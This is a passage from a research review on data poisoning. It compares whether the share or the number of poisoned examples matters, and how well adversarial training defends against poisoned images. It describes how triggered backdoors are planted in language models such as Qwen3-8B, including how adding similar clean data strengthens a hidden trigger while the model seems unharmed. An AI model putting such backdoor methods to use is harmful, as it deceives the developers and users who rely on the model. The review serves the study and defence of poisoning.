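The share that matters is therefore the poisoned share among the examples to which the planted rule applies. With $m$ poisoned examples and $k$ clean ones that contradict the rule, it is

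$$\frac{m}{m+k}$$

If the poisoned examples teach a rule about all 7s, the number of clean examples that contradict them, $k$, grows with the data set. If they use a trigger that never occurs in clean data, $k$ is zero and the ratio of poisoned examples to all relevant examples is 1 at any size. A trigger that is rare in clean data falls between these cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that one clean document in a million contains the trigger phrase. Ten million clean documents would then include 10 with the phrase, and 250 poisoned documents would make up 96 percent of the relevant examples. A billion clean documents would include 1,000 with the phrase, and the same 250 poisoned documents would make up 20 percent. A number of poisoned documents that works at one data set size could therefore fail at a larger one, so a constant count makes sense only while few clean documents contain the trigger.

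The number of poisoned documents can matter even though poisoned data has a weight of only $p$ in the average training loss. If some parameters affect only inputs with the trigger, changing them does not change the clean loss. Clean batches therefore don't update these parameters, and the total update depends on the number of poisoned documents.

Real networks don't separate their parameters so neatly. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, which shouldn't happen if clean text had no effect on it. But 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining text survived later training on entirely clean data.

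### Evidence for the contradiction argument

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing whether the share or the number matters in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on risky financial advice. This training makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Some versions of the data attached a trigger to the bad advice, and some added clean answers to general questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that another language model judged coherent and harmful. The original model's rate was 4.8 percent.

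| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | Harmful with trigger | Harmful without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | n/a | 19.0–25.0 |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | n/a | 3.4–6.4 |
| 1,500 | Instruction to be malicious | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2 | 3.3–5.4 |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5 | at most 3.6 |

Clean data removed nearly all the harm from poison that had no trigger but did not remove the triggered behaviour, as the argument implies. The third row is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model told to be malicious may partly be obeying that instruction. The version with the meaningless tag avoids this problem but used four times as much poison. Each row comes from only two to four runs.

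The effect of poison without a trigger should depend on the share of poisoned examples, and one experiment suggests that it does. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from another model that had been instructed to love a particular country, person or religion. They filtered out mentions of the subject, but the trained models still picked up the attitude. With the share held at 40 percent, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

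A reader commenting on their post explains this with the contradiction argument, that the poison was meant to shift behaviour broadly, so all the clean data worked against it. But a factor of two is a small range to test, and the result would look the same if the effect had already levelled off at 2,000 poisoned examples. Keeping those 2,000 and raising the clean examples from 3,000 to 30,000 would be more informative. Draganov and colleagues also found that mixing equal parts clean data and poisoned answers to open-ended prompts had no effect. The poison share in that mixture was higher than 40 percent, so share can't be all that matters.

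The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues supports the claim that irrelevant data don't dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't show what adding much more relevant data would do. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But they always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the only data that grew were harmless instructions, which have no bearing on how the model should treat a harmful request.

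A trigger doesn't guarantee that poisoning a small share of the data will work. According to Clarke and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that a triggered backdoor failed when the attacker poisoned less than about 5 percent of the human preference data used to train a chatbot.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data helps the attacker. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words, but a copy of a model can pick up the original's habits from such data, an effect called subliminal learning. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time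 if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the same 5,000 lists still produced no German when repeated for as many steps as the large mixture took. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German in at most 4 percent of answers. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, since general instruction data had no such effect in this experiment. With the data set fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs averaged 36.7 percent at the same mixture.

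Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression on two features. The task feature represents what all the number prompts have in common, and the trigger feature represents the name Michael. Let $b_{task}$ and $b_{trig}$ be how much German behaviour the model attributes to each. A poisoned example has both features and a target of 1. A clean example has only the task feature and a target of 0. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and leaving out random noise, training minimises

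$$n_p(1-b_{task}-b_{trig})^2 + n_c\,b_{task}^2 + a\,b_{task}^2 + c\,b_{trig}^2$$

The last two terms are penalties for changing the original model. A name is a small part of the prompt, so the model has to change more to make the name matter, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$b_{trig} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}, \qquad b_{task} = \frac{c}{a+n_c}\,b_{trig}$$

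The table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values, $a$ = 50 and $c$ = 1,500.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean examples, the number task and the name always appear together, so either could explain the German answers. The model relies on the task because doing so incurs a smaller penalty. Ordinary conversations don't include the number task, so the model answers them in English and seems unharmed. Clean lists include the task without German, which forces the task's coefficient down, and the model can then fit the poisoned lists only through the name.

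The same regression also shows how share and count can each be the right measure. If the poison has no trigger, the solution is

$$b_{task} = \frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c+a}$$

which is almost exactly the poison share. For the two mixtures that Draganov and colleagues tested, it gives 0.396 and 0.398. With a trigger and unlimited clean data, $b_{trig}$ approaches $n_p/(n_p+c)$, which depends only on the count. This also implies that too few poisoned examples will fail regardless of how much clean data surrounds them. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 produced 18 percent German answers and 1,500 produced 70 percent.

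Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't account for some of their results. Contrary to the formula, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from poison alone once it had about 50,000 examples. With 500 poisoned lists, adding too much clean data weakened the backdoor again as the average batch fell below one poisoned list. But measurements inside the network fit the explanation fairly well. A copy trained only on poison had shifted slightly towards German for every name, while one trained on the mixture had shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for the others.

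### Mislabelled digits

The effect also appears in an image classifier, which is closer to the experiments on accuracy. Clarke and colleagues started with a small network already trained to classify the ten MNIST digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, and on 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network classify it as a 7, although none of the poisoned images showed those digits.

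This happened for 9.8 percent of the patched test digits. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the trigger patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent, even though the poison share fell from 20 percent to 4.3 percent. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2 percent, so the effect depended on which clean digits were added. All the runs had the same number of training steps, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

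With or without the clean images, the backdoor made the network read almost all patched test images of 0 to 4 as a 7. Adding the clean images extended the backdoor to digits on which the network had never seen the patch. With the 9,000 clean images, the network read at most 0.3 percent of unpatched test digits as a 7.

### What carries over to accuracy

If one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor doesn't affect other inputs, a backdoor that works every time lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The 250-document result therefore supports a claim about how the number of poisoned examples affects triggered behaviour, but not about how it affects clean accuracy.

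For accuracy, the theoretical case is stronger for the share of poisoned examples than for their number. The Kearns–Li bound and the effect of random label flips on an ideal classifier both depend on the share, whatever the size of the data set. But a constant share doesn't guarantee constant damage, since Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks weakened on larger data sets at the same ratio. That result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the number determines the damage, because the number of poisoned digits rose while the damage fell. The experiment by Draganov and colleagues supports the view that share matters for broad changes in attitude, but they did not measure classification errors.

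The dilution results don't support a simple rule based on either the share or the number of poisoned examples. Adding clean examples lowered the share but left the number unchanged, yet the triggered behaviour grew because the clean examples resembled the poison. In the regression, the same clean examples cut the effect on the untriggered task from 0.96 to 0.01. A developer who adds matching clean data to protect accuracy could succeed but also strengthen a backdoor.

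The distinction between share and number matters most for the largest models. Poisoning 3 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text would take 7.8 billion tokens, more than 18,000 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 poisoned documents.

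## The case that adversarial training removes the damage

Nearly all the accuracy losses described so far occurred under ordinary training. In perturbation poisoning, where the attacker changes existing inputs slightly and keeps their labels correct, adversarial training can recover most of the lost accuracy even if the attacker has altered every training image. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the main theoretical argument for this defence. The argument starts from the fact that distance is symmetric, so if a poisoned image is close to the original, the original is equally close to the poisoned image.

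### Why the search covers the original image

Suppose the attacker moves each input $x_i$ to $x_i'$, a distance of at most $r_p$, and leaves the correct label $y_i$ in place. The developer never sees $x_i$. But adversarial training looks for the highest loss anywhere within $r_t$ of $x_i'$, and if $r_t$ is at least $r_p$, the original is somewhere in that region. The highest loss in the region can't be lower than the loss at the original. Averaging over all the examples gives

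$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r_t} L(\theta, x_i'+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The left side is the loss on the original data, which the developer wants to reduce but can't measure. The right side is what adversarial training minimises. If the right side is small, the left side must be small too. This holds for any model and any share of perturbed examples, since an unaltered example is at distance zero from itself.

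In a numerical example, a classifier on a line has the loss $\max(0,\, 1-2yx)$. The original data are a positive example at 0.4 and a negative one at −0.3, with losses of 0.2 and 0.4, so the average loss is 0.3. The attacker moves each example 0.2 further from the boundary, to 0.6 and −0.5. Both losses are now zero, so ordinary training cannot lower them further by improving the classifier. The table shows the average loss that adversarial training computes on the poisoned data.

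| Training radius $r_t$ | Average worst-case loss | At least the original loss of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes, exactly equal |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |

If the attacker instead moves both examples 0.2 towards the boundary, the worst-case loss at $r_t$ = 0.2 is 1.1. The bound still holds, but it is far above the true loss of 0.3 because the search can move each example a further 0.2 in the same direction, up to 0.4 from its original position.

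The same inequality applies to errors, so it guarantees that the model's clean accuracy is at least as high as its robust accuracy around the poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 this guarantee is weak, because robust accuracy is low even without poison. The large network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8 percent, while researchers usually measure clean accuracy above 80 percent after using this defence. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the defence to help, but only experiments can show how much.

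### The version for distributions

Tao and colleagues state their theorem for whole distributions of data, so they need a measure of distance between distributions. One distribution can be turned into another by moving probability from place to place. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the length of the longest move, under the plan that keeps the longest move as short as possible. More familiar Wasserstein distances average over the moves. If an attacker shifts 1 percent of the examples by 100 units and there is no shorter way to make the change, the average move is 1 unit but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 100. Tao and colleagues treat any move that changes a label as infinitely long.

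A Wasserstein ball $B(\hat D, r)$ is then the set of all distributions that an attacker could make from $\hat D$ by moving no example further than $r$ and changing no labels. Write $D$ for the original distribution, $\hat D$ for the poisoned one, $R(f, D)$ for the average loss of a classifier $f$ on $D$, and $R_{adv}$ for its average worst-case loss within $r$. If $\hat D$ is in the ball around $D$,

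$$R(f, D) \;\le\; \max_{D' \in B(\hat D,\, r)} R(f, D') \;=\; R_{adv}(f, \hat D)$$

The inequality holds because the distance is symmetric, so $D$ is also in the ball around $\hat D$. The equality holds because moving every example by up to $r$ does the most harm when each one moves to its own worst nearby point, and adversarial training searches for those points.

### Cues that are easy to learn and easy to break

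Tao and colleagues use an artificial problem to explore how a faint perturbation misleads a classifier, which the distance argument doesn't explain. One strong feature averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. Many weak features average only $+\eta$ and $-\eta$. All the features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $\eta$ = 0.01, a single weak feature is almost useless, but 10,000 of them together are as informative as the strong one. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature in proportion to its average.

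An attacker who can move every feature by 0.02 barely affects the strong feature, but can reverse all the weak ones, from 0.01 to −0.01. The attacker can instead triple them to 0.03, so that the classifier relies on them too much.

Adversarial training within the same radius changes the weights. In this problem, the best robust linear classifier subtracts $r_t$ from the size of each feature's average and ignores any feature whose average is smaller than $r_t$. Reversed weak features have a size of 0.01, less than the radius of 0.02, so they get no weight. Tripled ones get a weight of 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is what they deserved originally. The resulting accuracy on clean data, in percent, is:

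| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Weak features reversed | 50.0 | 84.1 |
| Weak features tripled | 89.7 | 92.1 |

On clean data, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 8 points because it ignores weak features that were useful. When the attacker reverses those features, adversarial training recovers 34 of the 42 points lost, and the other 8 are lost to the defence, not the poison. In the last row, adversarial training does better on poisoned data than on clean data because the attacker exaggerates the weak features, which cancels out what adversarial training subtracts from them.

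The same mechanism seems to operate in real images. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, took a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and used 250 steps of PGD to find small changes that fooled it. They then trained a new ResNet-18 on the altered images with their correct labels. It classified 99.99 percent of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16 percent of the same images in their original form. Each original was within 8 brightness levels of an image the ResNet-18 had learned, so these errors are exactly the kind that adversarial training is designed to find.

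In another version of the attack, Fowl and colleagues altered all the images in one class to resemble the same wrong class. A network trained on dogs with faint cat-like patterns then labeled clean cats as dogs. The perturbations therefore contain real information about the wrong class. When they replaced each correct label with the class the original network had assigned to the altered image, accuracy on clean data rose from 6.25 to 75.69 percent.

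The cues can be very simple. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used only a linear classifier to make perturbations that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.11 to 12.77 percent. Making them took under a minute on one graphics processor. They argue that such poison makes deep networks behave more like linear models. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) consider this explanation incomplete. They point out that some effective perturbations are no easier for a linear model to separate by class than clean images, and that linear classifiers trained on poisoned data can still reach over 30 percent accuracy when deep networks fall to 10 percent. The distance argument holds whichever explanation is right, because it doesn't depend on what the perturbation looks like.

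### The experiments of 2021

Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The attacker perturbed every training image by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. One attack generated the perturbations with a network trained for that purpose. Four others used an ordinary classifier to push images either towards a wrong class or further into their own, with either a separate perturbation for each image or one pattern per class. The last attack added a random pattern to each class. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, and its last column compares each result with adversarial training on clean data.

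| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Points restored | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 85.18 | n/a | n/a |
| From a purpose-trained network | 15.76 | 82.84 | 67.08 | 2.34 |
| Towards a wrong class, per image | 15.70 | 84.18 | 68.48 | 1.00 |
| Towards own class, per image | 61.35 | 86.74 | 25.39 | −1.56 |
| Towards a wrong class, shared | 9.40 | 86.37 | 76.97 | −1.19 |
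| Towards own class, shared | 13.58 | 83.18 | 69.60 | 2.00 |
| Random pattern per class | 10.12 | 84.57 | 74.45 | 0.61 |

Adversarial training removed almost all the damage from poisoning in every case. With the purpose-trained network, for example, the defended model was 11.78 points less accurate than an ordinary model trained on clean data. Adversarial training itself accounts for 9.44 of those points, and the poison for only 2.34.

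The negative numbers may reflect a real gain in accuracy. Pushing each image further into its own class resembles tripling the weak features in the artificial problem, where adversarial training also did better with poison than without. Tao and colleagues tried two other versions of adversarial training, and both again scored higher after training on these images than on clean ones. But they ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

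Training with random noise of the same size as the worst-case changes left accuracy at 17 percent against the purpose-trained network and 28 percent against the random patterns. Varying the images therefore isn't enough, and most of the protection comes from searching for the worst change.

Fowl and colleagues' attack with wrong-class patterns lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56 to 7.25 percent, again with every image perturbed by up to 8 levels. Adversarial training raised it to 83.01 percent, averaged over five runs. The best of the other six defences they tried, which clips the training gradients and adds noise to them, reached only 24.61 percent. They don't report adversarial training on clean data, so it's unclear exactly how much of the remaining 11.55-point gap is due to the poison. It is probably not much, because adversarial training on clean data lowered accuracy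 by 9.44 points in Tao and colleagues' experiments.

Fowl and colleagues list the success of adversarial training as a limitation of their attack. This is useful evidence for the defence because they had set out to make the attack strong.

### When the defence costs more than the poison

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more as the training radius grows. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, its accuracy was 94.45 percent with ordinary training, 91.95 percent at a radius of 2 brightness levels, 89.77 at 4, 87.54 at 6 and 85.10 at 8. Each additional 2 levels lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

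Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on harder data. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 76.13 to 47.91 percent under adversarial training without any poison. Their attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.56 to 1.45 percent, so a defence that lowers accuracy by 28 points might still be worthwhile if an attacker has perturbed every training image. However, they give no result for adversarial training on the poisoned ImageNet, and they expect the poison to make the drop in accuracy larger.

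If part of the data is clean, the defence can easily cost more than the attack. Fowl and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of perturbed images, using a version of their attack without a chosen wrong class:

| Share of images perturbed | Clean accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 20% | 93.65% |
| 50% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 88.23% |
| 90% | 85.34% |
| 100% | 6.25% |

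With 90 percent of its images perturbed, the undefended network was still about as accurate as the adversarially trained network that Tao and colleagues gave only clean images. Against this attack, a developer would therefore gain little from adversarial training at radius 8 unless nearly every image were poisoned, though this threshold is approximate because the two set-ups differ. A stronger attack, such as Yu and Sakuma's at radius 25, changes the threshold, but adversarial training at that radius would reduce accuracy by far more than 9 points.

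Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data, so papers that compare an adversarially trained model on poisoned data only with a normally trained model on clean data make the poison look more durable than it is. For example, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5 percent accuracy for adversarial training on its poisoned data, 21.5 points below normal training on the original examples. If adversarial training itself lowered accuracy about as much there as in the CIFAR-10 experiments above, it would explain nearly half of that gap, and the rest would be damage from the poison that adversarial training failed to remove.

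Adversarial training lowers overall accuracy, and Tao and colleagues warn that it may also widen differences in accuracy between groups in the data, so the loss may fall mostly on a few groups.

### Results from 2026

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with several training radii and ten kinds of perturbation, most newer than those of 2021. They perturbed every image by at most 8 levels. The table shows the clean accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with no poison and with five of the ten perturbations.

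| Training radius | No poison | Error-minimising noise | Fowl and colleagues' attack | Autoregressive noise | Transferable noise | Game-theoretic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 17.41 | 11.25 | 12.04 |
| 2 | 91.95 | 52.81 | 22.48 | 92.45 | 91.70 | 17.66 |
| 4 | 89.77 | 84.29 | 88.14 | 89.81 | 89.29 | 71.21 |
| 6 | 87.54 | 85.42 | 85.48 | 87.09 | 86.07 | 86.54 |
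| 8 | 85.10 | 84.57 | 82.70 | 84.54 | 84.10 | 84.37 |

At radius 8, where the guarantee applies, all five are within 2.4 points of the accuracy without poison, as are eight of the full set of ten. The other two reduced accuracy more, to 75.72 and 70.56 percent.

The theorem often requires a larger radius than the one that works best in practice. Against Fowl and colleagues' attack, halving the radius from 8 to 4 raised accuracy by 5.4 points, because the smaller radius still disrupted the poison and itself reduced accuracy less. Against the autoregressive noise, even a radius of 2 was enough. But against the game-theoretic noise, a radius of 4 gave 13 points less accuracy than a radius of 8. Choosing a small radius therefore means guessing which attack the data contain. Tao and colleagues had already seen this in 2021, using a limit on the total change to an image instead of a limit per pixel.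 With an attack radius of 0.5, the best training radius ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the attack.

Other recent work tries to keep the worst-case search but lose less accuracy. UEraser, a method from 2023, makes several distorted copies of each image, for example with the colour channels shuffled, and trains on whichever copy has the highest loss. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tested it on six fully perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 reached 83.88 percent accuracy on the version with error-minimising noise, between 88.39 and 90.21 percent on the other five, and 91.93 percent on clean data. That is a considerably smaller loss of accuracy than with adversarial training at radius 8, though Dang and colleagues didn't run adversarial training.

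UEraser's distortions aren't guaranteed to include the change that would undo the attacker's perturbation, so the distance argument doesn't apply to them. This seems to matter in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that UEraser reached only about 70 percent accuracy on two kinds of poison that other researchers had designed to survive adversarial training, whereas adversarial training at the full radius of 8 reached 85.99 percent on both. Dang and colleagues' method, which learns its distortions from one kind of poison, has a similar weakness. It reached 80.0 percent on the error-minimising noise it had learned from, but 22.1 percent on autoregressive noise.

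Adversarial training is no longer the most accurate defence. Zhu and colleagues also tested D-VAE, which uses a neural network to purify the images before ordinary training. With D-VAE, accuracy ranged from 84.86 to 91.49 percent across eight kinds of poison, higher in every case than with adversarial training at radius 8. On clean data, D-VAE's accuracy was 93.29 percent.

The search also takes time. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found that training time grew linearly with the number of search steps, and proposes replacing the search with a penalty that needs no gradients with respect to the input. On MNIST, one comparison found no difference between this penalty and adversarial training with 40 steps per update. Clean accuracy was 99.53 percent with the penalty, 99.46 percent with 40-step training and 99.48 percent with ordinary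 training. The penalty would be a much faster defence if it also worked on poisoned data, but the evidence so far is for altered test inputs on an easy data set.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem covers only attackers who change each input by a limited amount, measured the same way the developer measures it in adversarial training. Dang and colleagues mention an attack that changes a single pixel in each image. The change may be hard to notice, but a pixel that goes from dark to bright changes by far more than 8 brightness levels, so the original image lies outside the region that adversarial training searches.

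An experiment by Tao and colleagues shows how much the results of adversarial training depend on which changes to the images it allows. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle. Ordinary networks learned only the digit. When the researchers randomised the digits, an ordinary network was 49.1 percent accurate, no better than guessing. An earlier attempt at adversarial training, which allowed a moderate change to every pixel, reached 51.6 percent. Accuracy rose to 91.2 percent when Tao and colleagues instead allowed unlimited changes to the digit and none to the photograph. They knew which half of the image contained the shortcut, but a developer using scraped data usually wouldn't.

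The argument requires correct labels, because adversarial training would otherwise enforce the wrong label on the original picture too. It also doesn't apply to examples that the attacker made up and added, because they have no clean original to recover.

The developer has to guess the radius, and it must be at least as large as the attacker's. In the numerical check, a radius half the size of the attacker's gave a worst-case loss of 0.1 when the true loss was 0.3. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, but it reduces clean accuracy and loosens the bound.

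The bound is guaranteed only if the search finds the worst nearby input, because an input with a lower loss may fall below the loss on the original and break the inequality. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input for a neural network. In tests on Mądry and colleagues' network, seven steps of PGD found fewer errors than twenty did. Training must also reduce the worst-case loss to a low value. If that loss stays high, the bound still holds, but the loss on the original could also be high.

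Finally, the model has to generalise. The inequality for a finite training set limits the loss on the original versions of the developer's own images, not on new ones. The version for distributions covers new images, but only through the average worst-case loss over all possible poisoned data, which the developer can only estimate from a sample. Tao and colleagues list the lack of a bound on this last step as a limitation. They also assume that the developer shuffles the examples. If the order of the data carries information, as in a time series, an attacker may be able to exploit patterns across examples that the theorem doesn't cover.

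## The case that adversarial training leaves damage behind

Between 2021 and 2023, four groups of researchers perturbed whole training sets and still harmed adversarially trained models. Their results are consistent with the distance argument, by which the loss on the original images can't exceed the worst-case loss on the poisoned ones if the training radius is at least as large as the poison radius. Two attacks used a poison radius larger than the training radius, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Another lowered robust accuracy, which the argument doesn't cover. Only one substantially lowered clean accuracy at equal radii, which was possible because the argument sets only an upper limit on the loss, and that limit can be high.

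### How the limit can hold while accuracy falls

In a hypothetical case, a positive example lies at 0.3 on a line and a negative one at −0.3. The attacker and the developer both have a radius of 0.2. Without poison, adversarial training is easy, because a rule that labels everything above 0 positive still classifies both examples correctly after either is moved by up to 0.2.

The attacker now moves the two examples closer together, to 0.1 and −0.1. The regions that adversarial training searches overlap, since each example can reach 0. Whatever class a rule assigns to 0, it misclassifies one of the two examples in the worst case, so no rule can have a worst-case error below 50 percent. The table compares three rules.

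| Rule | Worst-case error on poisoned data | Error on original data |
|---|---|---|
| Positive above 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Positive above −0.2 | 50% | 0% |
| Positive everywhere | 50% | 50% |

The inequality holds in every row. But adversarial training rejects the first rule, which it would have selected on clean data, and does not favor the second over the third. The developer may therefore end up with a perfect classifier or a useless one.

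For image classifiers, the guarantee leaves an attacker plenty of room to reduce clean accuracy. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports 82.17 percent clean accuracy and 46.99 percent robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8 brightness levels. Clean accuracy could therefore fall by 35 points without violating the guarantee.

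### Entangled features

Most perturbation attacks add a shortcut to each image, which adversarial training can often remove. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, instead made images of different classes resemble one another in the features that a network uses to tell them apart.

Wen and colleagues' code first trains a reference network and then computes a centroid for each class, the average of the internal features that the network extracts from that class's images. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two ways to make the perturbations from there. The "push" version moves each image's features away from the centroid of its own class, and the "pull" version moves them towards the centroid of the nearest other class. With $\phi$ for the network's features, $\mu_y$ for the centroid of the image's own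 class and $\mu_{y'}$ for the nearest other one, the two versions look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r_p} \|\phi(x+\delta)-\mu_y\| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|\le r_p} \|\phi(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|$$

This is like moving the two examples on the line closer together. The labels are still correct, but the images no longer support them as well.

With both radii at 8, the attack lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 points. Wen and colleagues call this seven times the effect of existing methods, which implies that those methods lowered accuracy by about 2 points. But the multiple depends on the set-up. Tao and colleagues tested Fowl and colleagues' attack in 2022, also with both radii at 8, and found that it lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points, from 82.17 to 77.35 percent.

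Wen and colleagues also equate their 13.31-point loss in accuracy with discarding 83 percent of the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adversarial training on about 8,500 clean images would produce a model roughly as accurate as adversarial training on all 50,000 poisoned ones. A photographer who published her whole collection with these perturbations would protect it from use in other people's models about as well as if she withheld five of every six pictures.

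Other experiments support this conversion. In Tao and colleagues' tests, adversarial training on 10 percent of the clean CIFAR-10 images gave 63.90 percent clean accuracy, and training on 20 percent gave 70.99 percent. Linear interpolation between these results gives about 68.9 percent accuracy for 17 percent of the data, 13.3 points below the result for the full set.

The comparison makes the damage sound larger than the accuracy figure does, because most of the data in a large data set adds little accuracy. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021), discarding 40 percent of the clean images lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 2.5 points, while discarding 80 percent lowered it by 11.2. The network also still learns from the poisoned images, since its accuracy is well above the roughly 10 percent expected if it had learned nothing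 from them.

This result contradicts what many researchers had concluded from earlier experiments, that poison hardly harms an adversarially trained model when the training radius is at least the poison radius. It is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that the theorem's limit on the loss is loose enough for an attacker to lower accuracy by 13 points.

### Poison with a larger radius than the training

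Wang and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels, four times the developer's radius of 8. The larger radius alone was not enough to cause a large loss of accuracy. When Fowl and colleagues' attack was enlarged to 32 levels, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 still reached 78.83 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.14 percent without poison.

Wang and colleagues traced the weakness of older attacks partly to the network attackers use to make the perturbations. An ordinarily trained network relies on brittle cues, so perturbations made with it contain those cues, which adversarial training ignores. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, robust accuracy fell from about 50 to about 30 percent.

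It also mattered which wrong class each perturbation pushed an image towards. Adversarial training still worked when the attacker picked that class at random for each image, or always picked the one the network rated most or least likely. It failed when all the images of one class were pushed towards the same wrong class and every class had a different target. The network then learns to mistake one class's features for another's, as in Fowl and colleagues' attack with wrong-class patterns.

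Finally, the researchers made the perturbations with an initially untrained network instead of a finished one. They alternated between updating the perturbations and adversarially training the network to assign the poisoned images to their wrong classes, stopping once it did so for 99 percent of the images. This lowered robust accuracy from 31.4 percent to 0.6 percent.

The finished attack lowered clean accuracy from 85.14 to 56.52 percent on CIFAR-10, from 57.52 to 46.72 percent on the 100-class CIFAR-100, and from 91.43 to 63.88 percent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A developer watching the training run would see nothing wrong, because the network withstood worst-case changes on over 95 percent of its poisoned training images, compared with about 70 percent in a clean run. Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, did no better on CIFAR-10, with clean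 accuracy of 56.51 and 56.40 percent.

In a test closer to the purpose of unlearnable examples, Wang and colleagues perturbed 5,338 photographs of ten people's faces. A model adversarially trained on these photographs identified the right person in 40.82 percent of clean test photographs, compared with 81.34 percent for a model trained on the originals.

An obvious reply is to raise the training radius. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, keeping the poison radius at 32. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured against test-time changes of up to 8 levels.

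| Training radius | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.62 | 18.05 | 29.26 | 0 |
| 4 | 90.17 | 22.16 | 41.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 85.14 | 56.52 | 51.71 | 0.57 |
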